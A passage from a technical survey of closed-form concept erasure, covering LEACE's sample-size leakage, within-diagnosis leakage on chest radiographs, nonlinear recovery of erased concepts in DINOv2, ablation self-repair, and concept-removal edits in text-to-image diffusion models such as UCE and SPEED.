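Scrubbing with LEACE also made some activations grow until the computation failed. Unlike an orthogonal projection, an oblique one can lengthen a vector. In the worked example, LEACE sends (0, 1) to (1, 1). The team solved this by mixing the LEACE matrix with SAL's whenever LEACE increased the total variance. The mixture keeps the guarantee because both matrices map c to zero. In exact arithmetic, LEACE cannot increase the total variance of its own fitting data, since the part it removes is uncorrelated with the part it keeps, so rounding error may have contributed to the growth.

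### Class means estimated from a sample

The theorem concerns the true class means, but an editor only has estimates. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, work out roughly how much this matters. Suppose the editor fits LEACE on n examples with d dimensions, and a share p of them have the concept. In whitened coordinates, each entry of the estimated mean difference has a variance of about 1 / (n p(1 − p)). LEACE removes the estimated direction and leaves the estimation error in the other d − 1. For a concept that stands out clearly from the noise, the squared distance between the true class means after erasure is therefore about

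(d − 1) / (n p(1 − p)).

This doesn't depend on how strong the concept was before the edit.

Their usual measure of leakage is AUROC, the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random one without it, which is 0.5 at chance. With 768 dimensions and equal classes, their formula limits a linear attacker's AUROC to about 0.89 if the editor used 1,000 examples, 0.65 with 10,000 and 0.55 with 100,000. Actual attackers should do worse, because they must estimate the leftover direction from their own data.

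The same team tested this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labeled with attributes such as smiling or wearing earrings. On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5 every time, as the theorem requires. On new photographs, linear attackers scored between 0.538 and 0.554 on average, depending on the image model. Attackers that used a small neural network scored between 0.863 and 0.903.

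LEACE does much worse when fitted on small samples. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, fitted it on 120 examples from language models with 1,536 to 4,096 dimensions. The concepts were instructed behaviors such as sycophancy and optimism. A new linear probe still reached an average AUROC of 0.730 on held-out examples, down from 0.928 before erasure. Checking erasure only on the fitting data can't reveal this leakage, because LEACE guarantees that linear probes fail there.

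### Leakage within a profession or a diagnosis

Equal means over a whole population don't imply equal means within each part of it. For example, *LEACE* removed one direction from BERT's vectors for the biographies in the previous section, which reduced linear gender prediction to chance. The profession classifier's typical gap between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084, and its accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the classifier on the edited vectors raised accuracy to 78.1%, but the gap grew back to 0.158.

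A small medical example shows why. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a collapsed lung (D = 1) and half do not (D = 0). A chest tube is the treatment, and 80% of the first group and 20% of the second have one (T = 1). If the activations are simply (D, T), then LEACE, asked to erase T, returns (D − 0.6T, 0) plus a constant. The first coordinate becomes:

| | Tube | No tube |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 0.4 | 1.0 |
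| No collapsed lung | −0.6 | 0.0 |

Patients with and without tubes both average 0.2, so the concept is linearly guarded. But among patients with the same diagnosis, those with a tube score exactly 0.6 lower, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can tell from the score who has a tube. The diagnosis is also harder to detect, because the difference between the typical sick patient, who has a tube, and the typical healthy one, who doesn't, has shrunk from 1 to 0.4.

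He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable. The covariance between a score and T equals the average covariance among patients with the same diagnosis plus a second part, which arises because sick patients have different scores and more tubes. Global erasure sets the sum to zero. If the score still separates sick from healthy on average, the second part is not zero, so the first must cancel it. Whenever the task and the concept are associated, an edit must therefore lose the linear task signal, the overall guarantee or the guarantee within each task class.

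They tested this on 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in New Zealand. Of the 1,423 images with a chest tube, 1,253 also showed a collapsed lung. Their method, TC-LEACE, uses the LEACE formula to remove only the covariance within each diagnosis. In the small example it returns (D, 0.6D), which preserves the diagnosis and contains no information about the tube beyond what the diagnosis provides. The table gives AUROC on new patients. The AUROC for tubes compares only patients with the same diagnosis, and the attacker is given that diagnosis.

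| | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear reader detects collapsed lung | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Nonlinear reader detects collapsed lung | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Linear attacker detects tube | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Better of linear and nonlinear attackers | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE substantially lowered the linear reader's score but left tubes detectable. A common privacy check would have missed this. The attacker scored 0.804 from the LEACE vectors alone, below the 0.886 possible from the diagnosis alone, which makes it look as if the vectors add nothing to the diagnosis.

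Some of the linear attacker's 0.606 comes from sampling error. In a follow-up test, the researchers fitted the erasers on the same images they were releasing. After LEACE, the linear attacker scored 0.564 among patients without a collapsed lung and 0.530 among those with one. After TC-LEACE, it scored 0.502 and 0.483. The leakage predicted by the theorem does occur here, but it is fairly small for linear attackers.

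The advantage of TC-LEACE also depends on a strong association between attributes. On CelebA, it preserved linear accuracy mainly for the most strongly associated pairs, and the planned test over all 85 pairs was not significant after correction for multiple testing.

Knowing every label doesn't help either. *LEACE* includes an "oracle" version that subtracts from each vector the part its label predicts, which is the smallest edit that equalizes the means. Other researchers had proposed the same operation for protecting medical images. When He and colleagues tried it, the nonlinear attacker's AUROC within a diagnosis rose from 0.877 to 0.944. The subtraction shifts patients with tubes differently from other patients with the same diagnosis. Part of that shift comes from the diagnosis, so the subtraction can make the two groups easier to tell apart.

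### Concepts that point in nearly the same direction

An editor may want to delete one concept and keep another whose direction is similar. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, calculate what this costs. Let u and v be directions of length 1 with inner product ρ, and suppose a matrix P keeps u and deletes v, so that Pu = u and Pv = 0. The vector u − ρv has length √(1 − ρ²), but P maps it to u, which has length 1. P must therefore stretch some vectors by a factor of at least

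1 / √(1 − ρ²).

The stretch factor is 2.3 for ρ = 0.9, 7.1 for ρ = 0.99 and 22 for ρ = 0.999. Noise in the stretched direction grows by the same factor. If the two directions are parallel or exactly opposite, no linear map can keep one and delete the other.

This doesn't contradict the LEACE theorem, which doesn't guarantee that u is preserved. The erasure damages the other concept instead. Samanta and colleagues trained 30 small networks to compress 16 features into four numbers and reconstruct them, with features A and B in exactly opposite directions. Erasing B with LEACE lowered its AUROC at the network's output from 0.853 to 0.502, but more than doubled the error in A, from 0.0203 to 0.0440.

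A nonlinear output stage can avoid that problem. When the researchers kept the compression fixed and trained the output stage to suppress B, B's AUROC fell to 0.504 and A's error didn't change. But this only hid B, since restoring one saved bias, the number that sets when B's output switches on, brought its AUROC back to 0.820.

### Protecting the task with SPLINCE

Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second condition to LEACE. If t is the covariance of the activations with the task label, their method, SPLINCE, finds the smallest edit for which

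Pc = 0 and Pt = t.

The first condition erases the concept, and the second leaves the covariance with the task unchanged. The solution is again a closed-form oblique projection, provided c and t are not parallel. It is the same as LEACE when the two directions are orthogonal after whitening.

In the hospital example, SPLINCE returns about (1.56, 0.94) multiplied by D − 0.6T, plus a constant, where LEACE returns (1, 0) multiplied by the same quantity. In the first coordinate, the average difference between sick and healthy patients is 0.64 under LEACE, and SPLINCE restores it to 1, its value before erasure. SPLINCE also widens the gap between patients with and without tubes who have the same diagnosis, from 0.6 under LEACE to 0.94. Because c and t are similar here (ρ = 0.88), SPLINCE stretches some vectors by a factor of 2.1, compared with 1.2 for LEACE.

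Both results contain only D − 0.6T, so a new linear classifier can learn the same amount from either. Holsteg et al. prove more generally that if two projections map the same directions to zero, an invertible linear map connects their outputs, so a linear classifier refitted without regularization makes identical predictions from both. In practice, He et al. found that SPLINCE and LEACE differed by at most 0.009 for refitted linear classifiers on the radiographs.

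The choice matters when the classifier is refitted with regularization or is frozen. Regularization penalizes large weights, so a refitted classifier prefers signals that are already large. A frozen classifier cannot adjust its weights, which is the usual situation inside a language model because retraining the last layer is rarely practical. Holsteg and colleagues tested both cases and report that SPLINCE preserved more task information than LEACE and SAL on the biographies and on Winobias, a test of gender stereotypes about occupations.

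Another approach separates the concepts before erasing one of them. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) train a transformation that reduces how much erasing the unwanted concept harms the task. Applying it before existing erasers raised accuracy on the worst-served group by 21.89 points on average, with similar leakage of the erased concept. Because the transformation must be trained, the combined method is no longer closed-form.

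### Shrinking a direction instead of deleting it

Some methods weaken a concept's direction without removing it, which does nothing to stop a linear reader that is refitted after the edit. If an edit multiplies a coordinate by 0.01, refitting can raise the reader's weight on that coordinate from 3 to 300 and produce the same score. More generally, if an edit replaces x with Ax and A has an inverse, the weights (A⁻¹)ᵀw give the same score on the edited vector as w gave on the original. LEACE works against refitted linear readers because P has no inverse, so no choice of weights can recover the direction it removed.

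Razdan and Balamurugan compared LEACE with their soft filter, which shrinks directions in which the activations vary a lot, on three language models and seven behaviors. New linear probes averaged 89.3% balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on the two classes) before the filter, after it, and after the removal of one random direction. They averaged 66.3% after LEACE, even though the erasers were fitted on so few examples.

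At the strength used, the filter shrank no direction by more than about 17% in fits to the full data, so the experiment was only a mild test of the algebra. With extreme shrinking, rounding and regularization would start to limit what a refitted probe can recover. Any component that keeps its old weights, such as the rest of the network, receives a weaker signal, so a soft filter can change a model's behavior without removing information that a new linear probe could use.

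## How later layers of a vision network recover an erased concept

LEACE prevents linear probes from detecting a concept at one layer, but the nonlinear layers above can still process whatever the erasure left behind. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed an erased concept through a vision network and worked out how ReLU units can recover it.

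### Erasing the background behind a bird

Fel and colleagues used a small version of DINOv2, a transformer that Meta trained on images without labels. This version has 12 blocks (layers) and represents an image as 384 numbers. They trained it to tell land birds from water birds on 2,066 pictures that combined photographs of birds and landscapes. Every training picture showed land birds on land and water birds on water, so the background predicted the label perfectly. The test set showed each bird on both backgrounds. Without any erasure, the trained network correctly identified only 51.6% of the birds in the combination of bird and background it classified least accurately.

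The researchers located the background in the network's activations by comparing images of 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds. They then applied LEACE at block 9 while continuing to train all the network's weights. Since the background still predicted the label, any change that made it usable again would lower the training loss. The table shows how well probes at block 9 could detect the background after erasure.

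| Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original linear probe | 0.44 |
| New linear probe | 0.59 |
| Nonlinear probe | above 0.98 |

The new linear probe does slightly better than chance, as other linear probes did on new data in the previous section.

Within two blocks, both kinds of linear probe could detect the background again. Since the original probes worked there, the signal must have returned to roughly its old directions. These results show that the later blocks encode the background, but not how much the bird classifier relied on it.

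### Equal means, different covariances

LEACE gives the activations the same average on both backgrounds. It doesn't equalize their covariances, which describe how the entries vary together.

Suppose block 9 had only two entries, x₁ and x₂, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlation is 0.8 on land and −0.8 on water. Any linear score averages zero on both backgrounds, so a linear probe learns nothing. But the product x₁x₂ averages 0.8 on land and −0.8 on water, and its sign alone gives the right background about 80% of the time.

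Two ReLU units in the next layer can turn this into a difference in means:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) = |x₁ + x₂|.

The two entries usually have the same sign on land and opposite signs on water, so their sum tends to be farther from zero on land. The average of |x₁ + x₂| is 1.51 on land and 0.50 on water, a difference that a linear probe can detect. The same pair of units separated the four clusters in the section on INLP and RLACE.

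Fel and colleagues found this pattern in DINOv2. At block 9, the points for the two backgrounds formed clouds with the same center but different orientations. A nonlinear probe that saw only the two directions of greatest variance scored 0.842, so other directions must carry much of the remaining signal. *MANCE* (2026), which develops an eraser for image and language models, also reports that after LEACE, nonlinear probes can recover a concept from directions in which the two classes have different variances.

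### The product inside a ReLU layer

A concept can end up in the covariances simply because a ReLU unit adds it to something else. Let b be the concept and a any other feature, and consider a unit that computes ReLU(a + b). Since ReLU(u) = ½(u + |u|), its output is

½(a + b + |a + b|).

Any function of b is the sum of an even part, which stays the same when b changes sign, and an odd part, which changes sign with b. The even part is half the sum of the outputs for b and −b:

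½(a + max(|a|, |b|)).

The odd part is half their difference:

½(b + m), where m = ½(|a + b| − |a − b|) = ab / max(|a|, |b|).

Fel and colleagues call m a compressed product. It has the same sign as ab, but its magnitude is the smaller of |a| and |b|. If a and b are independent and their distributions are symmetric around zero, m is uncorrelated with b, because m changes sign whenever a does. A linear probe can use the term ½b but not m.

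Erasing the concept from a single unit would delete the unit's whole output. In a layer with many units, however, the units' covariances with b form one direction, and LEACE removes only that direction. For example, the units ReLU(a + b) and ReLU(−a + b) have the same covariance with b, so LEACE removes their sum and keeps their difference, which equals a + m. The table shows the result for a = ±2 and b = ±1, with all four combinations equally likely.

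| a | b | ReLU(a + b) | ReLU(−a + b) | Difference | Size of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| −2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The difference averages zero for either value of b, so the concept is linearly guarded. But the size of the difference is 3 when b = 1 and 1 when b = −1. Two ReLU units in the next layer can compute this size, which equals 2 + b, so a linear readout can then recover the concept.

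A real layer has many units with different weights. Fel and colleagues show that a suitably weighted average over such units smooths the compressed product into approximately

ab / √(½πa² + b²),

with an error of at most 12%. DINOv2 uses GELU units instead of ReLU, but the argument carries over. Close to zero, GELU(u) is about 0.5u + 0.4u², so GELU(a + b) contains the ordinary product 0.8ab.

### How the output can depend on an erased concept

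After linear erasure, no linear function of the representation is correlated with the concept. The network's output can still be, and a result called Stein's lemma shows how. If b is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of the other inputs, then any reasonably smooth function f satisfies

Cov(f, b) = E[∂f/∂b].

The lemma follows from integration by parts, because the derivative of the normal density is −b times the density. The lemma means that the covariance of f with the concept equals the average sensitivity of f to the concept.

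Now let h be the representation after erasure. Its covariance with b is zero, so its average sensitivity is zero too:

E[∂h/∂b] = 0.

If the later layers compute the output F(h), the chain rule gives

Cov(F(h), b) = E[∇F(h)ᵀ ∂h/∂b].

When F is linear, its gradient ∇F is the same for every input, so it factors out of the average, and the remaining average of ∂h/∂b is zero. When F is nonlinear, ∇F depends on the input. If ∇F varies together with the sensitivity ∂h/∂b, the average of their product need not be zero.

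The pair of ReLU units illustrates this for a normally distributed b. When b is smaller in magnitude than a, the remaining difference a + m rises with b if a is positive and falls with b if a is negative. Its sensitivity to b is 1 in half the cases and −1 in the other half, so the average is zero. The next layer computes |a + m|, whose gradient is also 1 when a is positive and −1 when a is negative. The product of the sensitivity and the gradient is therefore always 1, and the output rises one for one with b.

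The first section used the Jacobian to follow a small change through the later layers for one input. By the covariance identity, an effect that averages zero over inputs at the edited layer can have a nonzero average in later layers, because the Jacobian varies from input to input.

### Repeated erasure in a small network

To see when a network learns to use this route, Fel and colleagues built one small enough to analyze. Its inputs were six ordinary features and one concept, all independent and normally distributed, and the label depended on all seven. The network had a residual stream of 32 numbers, with one ReLU block below the erasure and another above it. It trained for 10,000 steps before the first erasure and for 6,000 more afterward.

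The edit erased the direction of the stream's covariance with the concept by orthogonal projection, which meets the same linear condition as LEACE. When a least-squares probe's direction was removed instead, a new linear probe still recovered the concept perfectly.

Just after the first erasure, a nonlinear probe predicted the concept with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. In another set of five runs, R² was 0.90 to 0.93. It was 0.94 to 0.95 in untrained networks with random weights, so the ReLU layer produces the product code even without training.

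When the researchers kept removing the original direction, the network rebuilt the concept in another direction, and within 100 steps a linear probe could read it perfectly. When they recalculated the direction every 20 steps, the network eventually switched to the nonlinear code. The table shows the results near the end of the five runs. The best possible accuracy was 0.792 with the concept and 0.608 without it.

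| Erasure | Accuracy after a fresh erasure | Size of the nonlinear code relative to the representation |
|---|---|---|
| Original direction only | 0.57–0.60 | 0.05–0.06 |
| Recalculated every 20 steps | 0.79 | 0.27–0.29 |
| Recalculated every 20 steps, no block above | 0.50–0.51 | 0.11–0.13 |

In the second row, another linear erasure no longer harms the network, because the network doesn't depend on a linear signal. The third row confirms the covariance identity. Without a nonlinear block above the erasure, the network couldn't use the code. It did worse than a network that never had the concept, because it kept rebuilding the concept along the direction that its output layer used for the other features, so each erasure also removed part of those features.

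The nonlinear code took several hundred steps to become dominant. A linear signal is useful immediately because the later layers already read the direction in which it reappears. The product code helps only if the later block can decode it, and training does little to develop that decoding while the code is weak.

It is less clear how often the direction must change for the network to switch to the nonlinear code. Fel and colleagues varied the interval in a separate experiment with only one random seed. The network used the nonlinear code when they recalculated the direction at least every 10 steps, but kept rebuilding a linear signal when the interval was 20 steps or more. In the five other runs, however, the network switched to the nonlinear code at an interval of 20 steps.

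Other researchers have encountered the simpler problem of a concept that moves to a new direction. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) warns that, during training, a network that encodes data for transmission can route private information around a fixed LEACE eraser, and proposes refitting the eraser every five epochs. Results from the small network suggest that refitting can have a downside, although five epochs is probably much longer than 20 steps.

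### When the network is frozen

In both experiments by Fel and colleagues, the network could adapt to the erasure. People who erase a concept from a trained language model usually don't change its weights, so the later layers can only apply the computations they had already learned.

In the small network, the nonlinear probes showed that information about the concept survives erasure without any further training. But the network didn't use it at first. For the first few hundred training steps after a fresh erasure, accuracy stayed close to the level possible without the concept, because the block above had learned to read a linear signal, not a product.

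A version of the bird experiment with a frozen network supports the same conclusion. Fel and colleagues applied LEACE to DINOv2's last layer and trained only a new classifier on top. Whether this classifier was linear or had three layers, its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background came close to that of a classifier trained on balanced data. If the background survived there in nonlinear form, even the three-layer classifier did not rely on it much. But there were no frozen blocks between the eraser and the classifier, so the result is only weak evidence about erasure at block 9.

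Erased concepts become readable again in frozen networks with more layers above the erasure. The closest test is in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), which used LEACE to erase a measure of how extended an object looks.

| Point in the network | R² without erasure | R² with erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Output of block 1, where LEACE acts | 0.903 | about 0 |
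| After attention in block 2 | 0.912 | 0.909 |
| After the last block | 0.936 | 0.913 |

The signal had returned almost completely before it reached the next MLP, so the ReLU mechanism can't explain this recovery. Attention is also nonlinear, and it brings in information from other positions. The study's measurements don't show whether the network recomputed the old representation or formed a different one. The erasure also lowered the R² for redshift, a measure related to distance, by 0.105 at block 1, and R² was still 0.054 lower at the end. The information the eraser removed by accident therefore came back less completely than its target did.

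Attention may also have helped BERT recover the erased information in the experiment by Elazar and colleagues, because they did not apply the INLP projection to BERT's special marker tokens. When BERT could see the word, part of speech came back less fully if it was removed in the second half of the network, and probes on later layers scored 17 to 46 percentage points below normal. For hidden words, the trend was the opposite.

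All these probes were trained on the later layers after the erasure. A new probe can find the combination of units that now carries the concept, but the frozen layers above it may not use that combination. Recovery by a new probe is therefore weaker evidence than recovery by a probe trained before the erasure. Fel and colleagues saw the latter in the network that kept training. Someone could separate the two effects by repeating the block 9 erasure on a frozen DINOv2 and testing the old probes in blocks 10 to 12.

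### Compensation after removing a component

More research has examined what frozen networks do when they lose a whole component than when they lose one direction. In these experiments, called ablations, researchers replace the output of an attention head or layer, often with its output for an unrelated prompt. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, did this to each layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts. They measured the logit, or pre-softmax score, of the model's preferred next token. When they ablated an attention layer in the middle of the network, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the drop in this logit.

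Part of the recovery came from another attention layer that contributed more than before. The rest came from late MLPs that normally lower the preferred token's logit and now lowered it less. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, can't explain the recovery because this model didn't use it.

*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) also found the effect outside language models, in transformers for tabular data. Performance recovered after a middle or late layer was skipped, but mostly not after an early one was.

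*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. Models from several families compensated for the lost head, but the compensation was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the original loss. The paper attributes perhaps 30% of it to normalization. Removing a head's output usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the final normalization divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains.

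Normalization is only part of the explanation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) identifies backup heads in GPT-2 Small by how their contributions grow after an ablation. Holding the normalization factors at their original values raised the AUROC for identifying these heads from 0.941 to 0.983.

More recent work casts doubt on whether the later layers react at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied the strength of the signal from one or two important neurons in four language models as the models judged statements true or false. Of 81 later units and directions, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, and 52 of those opposed the signal. These 52 also opposed it in the intact model, so removing the signal removed their opposition too. The evidence covers one task and units chosen because their weights favor or suppress words about truth, although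 seven attention heads in GPT-2 Small behaved the same way on another task.

On this account, a network's output can stay stable after a concept is erased even if later layers don't recover the concept. Suppose a neuron adds 1 to a logit and a later unit responds by subtracting 0.7. Erasing the neuron's signal removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. An ablation study would measure 70% compensation, yet the network has regained no information about the signal. A backup head that finds the same information elsewhere in the prompt could produce the same 0.3 drop. McGrath and colleagues could not tell whether the compensating layers replaced the missing features or only their effect on the logit. Probes for the concept in the later layers would help distinguish the two cases.

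## Closed-form concept removal in image generators

Closed-form edits can also stop an image generator from reproducing a concept, such as a living artist's style or a well-known cartoon character. These edits change matrices that process the text prompt, so their proofs apply to vectors computed from words, not to the pictures users care about.

### How a prompt reaches the image

A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of perhaps 20 steps. Before the first step, a text encoder turns the prompt into one vector per token, called the token's text embedding. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, the encoder is CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions.

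The denoising network reads the embeddings through cross-attention. Each position in the unfinished image supplies a query vector q, and two matrices turn each token's embedding e into a key and a value:

k = W_k e and v = W_v e.

The attention layer takes the inner product of q with each key, scales the results by a constant, and applies a softmax to get a weight for each token. The output at that position is the weighted sum of the values. The keys therefore determine which tokens a position attends to, and the values determine what those tokens contribute.

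In fact editing, "key" refers to the input to the edited matrix. In concept removal, the input is the text embedding, and the attention keys and values are both outputs.

Least squares suits these two matrices because they act directly on the embeddings, with no nonlinear step first. The editor also knows the desired output in advance. To make an artist's name behave like the word "art", the editor sets the target output for the name to the old output for "art". This edit therefore doesn't need the gradient search that ROME and MEMIT use to find their target values.

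### Deriving the UCE update

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, use two lists of concepts, one to redirect and one to preserve. Let the columns of E be the embeddings to redirect, those of A their destinations, and those of K0 the embeddings to preserve. For each key or value matrix W, their method (UCE) finds the W′ that minimizes

‖W′E − W A‖² + ‖W′K0 − W K0‖².

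Setting the derivative to zero gives W′(E Eᵀ + K0 K0ᵀ) = W A Eᵀ + W K0 K0ᵀ, and so

W′ = W (A Eᵀ + K0 K0ᵀ) (E Eᵀ + K0 K0ᵀ)⁻¹.

This is the MEMIT formula with a = 1. The destination might be "art" for an artist's name or the empty prompt for nudity. UCE can also balance the gender of people drawn for a profession, but this requires repeatedly adjusting the destination based on sample images, so that use is not purely closed-form.

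The inverse exists only if the listed embeddings span the whole space, which has 768 dimensions in early Stable Diffusion. Gandikota and colleagues therefore add all 768 basis vectors (each with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere) to the list of embeddings to preserve. W′ generally can't satisfy all the resulting equations exactly.

### A worked example

Suppose W = I, and the editor wants to send the concept (1, 0) to zero and preserve (0.6, 0.8). These two vectors span the plane, so the formula works without the basis vectors. The matrix E Eᵀ + K0 K0ᵀ has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and the solution W′ has rows (0, 0.75) and (0, 1).

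W′ maps both listed concepts exactly to their targets. But it changes the unlisted concept (0, 1) to (0.75, 1), even though that concept is orthogonal to the one removed. The first coordinate of the input can't affect the output of W′, so the preserved concept's 0.6 has to come from the second coordinate. W′ makes the same addition to every other concept, in proportion to its second coordinate.

With the basis vectors included, the unlisted concept moves only to (0.13, 1), but neither listed concept maps exactly to its target. The removed concept becomes (0.55, 0), and the preserved one becomes (0.44, 0.8).

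### From text embeddings to images

If an edit leaves the keys and values of every token in a prompt unchanged, the model generates exactly the same image from the same starting noise. The argument is the same as in the first section, and it holds through the softmax and any number of denoising steps. The condition is easier to check than in a language model because the edit doesn't change the text encoder, so every cross-attention layer receives the same embeddings at every step.

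An edit can reduce the attention a preserved concept gets even if it leaves that concept's key and value unchanged. Suppose a prompt contains the preserved concept (0.6, 0.8) and the unlisted concept (0, 1), and an image position has the query (2, 0). Without the usual scaling, their scores before the edit are 1.2 and 0, so the preserved concept gets 77% of the attention. Replacing W_k with the W′ above raises the unlisted concept's score to 1.5, which reduces the preserved concept's share to 43%.

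Later steps build on such a change because the altered image supplies the next step's queries. *Zero-shot Image-to-Image Translation* (2023) notes that attention maps closely follow the structure of the image and differ from step to step. Samplers also usually amplify the prompt's effect. They predict the noise with and without the prompt, then multiply the difference by a constant, which is 7.5 in the *SPEED* experiments (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025). At that setting, any change in the prediction with the prompt grows 7.5-fold if the prediction without the prompt stays the same.

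The preservation guarantee can extend to whole images only for prompts in which no token's key or value changes. The removal guarantee covers the keys and values of the listed embeddings, but not the image the network generates from them. In CLIP, each token's embedding also includes information from earlier words, so the embeddings of tokens after an artist's name may still carry the style. Nor does the guarantee cover descriptions of the style that never use the name, because their embeddings are different.

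Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models*, measured how poorly a few text embeddings represent a concept. They trained one classifier on the text embeddings of six short phrases per concept and another on the cross-attention outputs that the same phrases produced during denoising. The second classifier recognized about five times as many new prompts about the concept as the first. The outputs vary with the image, the step and the layer, so they cover more of the ways a concept can appear. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) instead adds a second closed-form edit to self-attention, through which image positions exchange information, to suppress visual patterns that remain after the first edit.

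### Double projections

*Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines its goal in terms of images. The edited model should rarely generate the target, and its images for other prompts should follow nearly the same distribution as before. Like UCE, however, the method solves a problem about embeddings.

The paper argues that even an optimal least-squares solution can distort preserved concepts, just as a best-fit line can miss individual points. Let N = E Eᵀ + K0 K0ᵀ. When UCE redirects a single embedding e, the output for a preserved embedding p moves in the same direction, by the fraction

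eᵀN⁻¹p / eᵀN⁻¹e

of the target's own change. This is ROME's s(k) with N in place of C. In the worked example, the fraction is 0 without the basis vectors and 0.37 with them. More generally, it is zero whenever e lies outside the span of the preserved list. The objection therefore applies when that list fills the whole space, which UCE's basis vectors ensure.

The first of the two projections chooses the destination. It takes the point e* closest to e in the span of some "safe" concepts. The second requires D K0 = 0, as AlphaEdit does. If x is the part of e orthogonal to every preserved embedding, the update is

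D = W (e* − e) xᵀ / ‖x‖².

This update sends e exactly to the output for e* and leaves the preserved outputs unchanged, provided x is not zero. But it grows as x shrinks, as with the key (1, 0.01) in the first section. When the preserved list is long, Zhang and colleagues protect only its main directions, which makes preservation approximate.

The comparison between the method and UCE covered ten kinds of object and five artists' styles. The table shows how often an automatic classifier still recognized the target, and how many percentage points of accuracy the other concepts lost. FLUX is a newer generator.

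| Test | Target, unedited | Target, UCE | Target, double projections | Loss on others, UCE | Loss on others, double projections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 85.9 | 7.8 | 0.8 | 6.7 | 2.4 |
| Objects, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 86.0 | 10.5 | 0.7 | 5.1 | 1.8 |
| Objects, FLUX | 90.6 | 23.9 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Styles, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 79.5 | 14.5 | 11.7 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

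On Stable Diffusion, most of the advantage of double projections over UCE in removing objects comes from two of the ten objects, the cassette player and the golf ball. UCE's released code edits only the last token of a phrase, so "golf ball" becomes something like "golf sphere", and the model still draws golf balls. On the other eight objects, the average target accuracy in version 1.4 was 1.3% with UCE and 0.8% with double projections. In version 1.5, UCE was slightly better, at 0.4% compared with 0.9%.

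The advantage in preservation is more robust. With those two objects excluded, UCE still lowered scores on the other concepts by 5.0 points in version 1.4, compared with 1.9 for double projections. Both methods used the same fixed substitute for each object, so these results test only the second projection. In a separate test of the first projection on FLUX, redirecting "church" to "factory" left 12% of the images recognizable as churches, compared with 3% when projecting onto "tower" and "factory" together.

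The theorem guarantees no loss for preserved concepts, yet some loss remains. Zhang and colleagues explain that a word's embedding depends on its position and the words around it, so the embedding of "church" in a full prompt differs from that of "church" on the list. On FLUX they avoided this by editing the text encoder's first layer, before position and context affect the embedding. The losses were smaller, but the images for other concepts still changed somewhat. Some vectors in those prompts must therefore have changed, perhaps those of words that were not on the list.

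### SPEED and the choice of concepts to protect

SPEED also restricts the edit to the null space of preserved embeddings, but it keeps AlphaEdit's ridge penalty, so it redirects the target concept only approximately. The table shows each method applied to the worked example, without SPEED's additional constraints.

| Edit | Removed (1, 0) | Preserved (0.6, 0.8) | Unlisted (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
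| UCE, listed concepts only | (0, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.75, 1) |
| UCE with basis vectors | (0.55, 0) | (0.44, 0.8) | (0.13, 1) |
| Double projections | (0, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.75, 1) |
| SPEED | (0.61, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.29, 1) |

Li and colleagues prove a positive lower bound on UCE's preservation error, assuming that the list of preserved concepts includes the basis vectors. The bound can't hold in general, because UCE leaves preserved concepts unchanged when they are all orthogonal to the targets. But the practical concern is sound, because a long list leaves only an approximate null space, as it does in AlphaEdit.

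To choose which concepts to protect, SPEED therefore computes a trial edit with no protection and keeps only the concepts that this edit moves more than average. It then adds variations of those concepts. It also exactly preserves the start-of-text marker and the empty prompt, which the generator uses for every image.

This selection mattered more than the projection. Li and colleagues removed Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measured how much the images in four other artists' styles changed, using FID, a distance between two sets of images. Plain null-space editing scored 50.4, worse than UCE's average of 44.5. The score fell to 48.2 when they protected the marker and the empty prompt, to 38.0 when they also selected the list, and to 29.4 when they added the variations.

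The selection can drop a vector that the final edit moves, though. In the worked example, the trial edit doesn't move (0, 1), so SPEED would drop it from the list. The final edit then moves it to (0.29, 1), because protecting (0.6, 0.8) makes the edit depend on the second coordinate.

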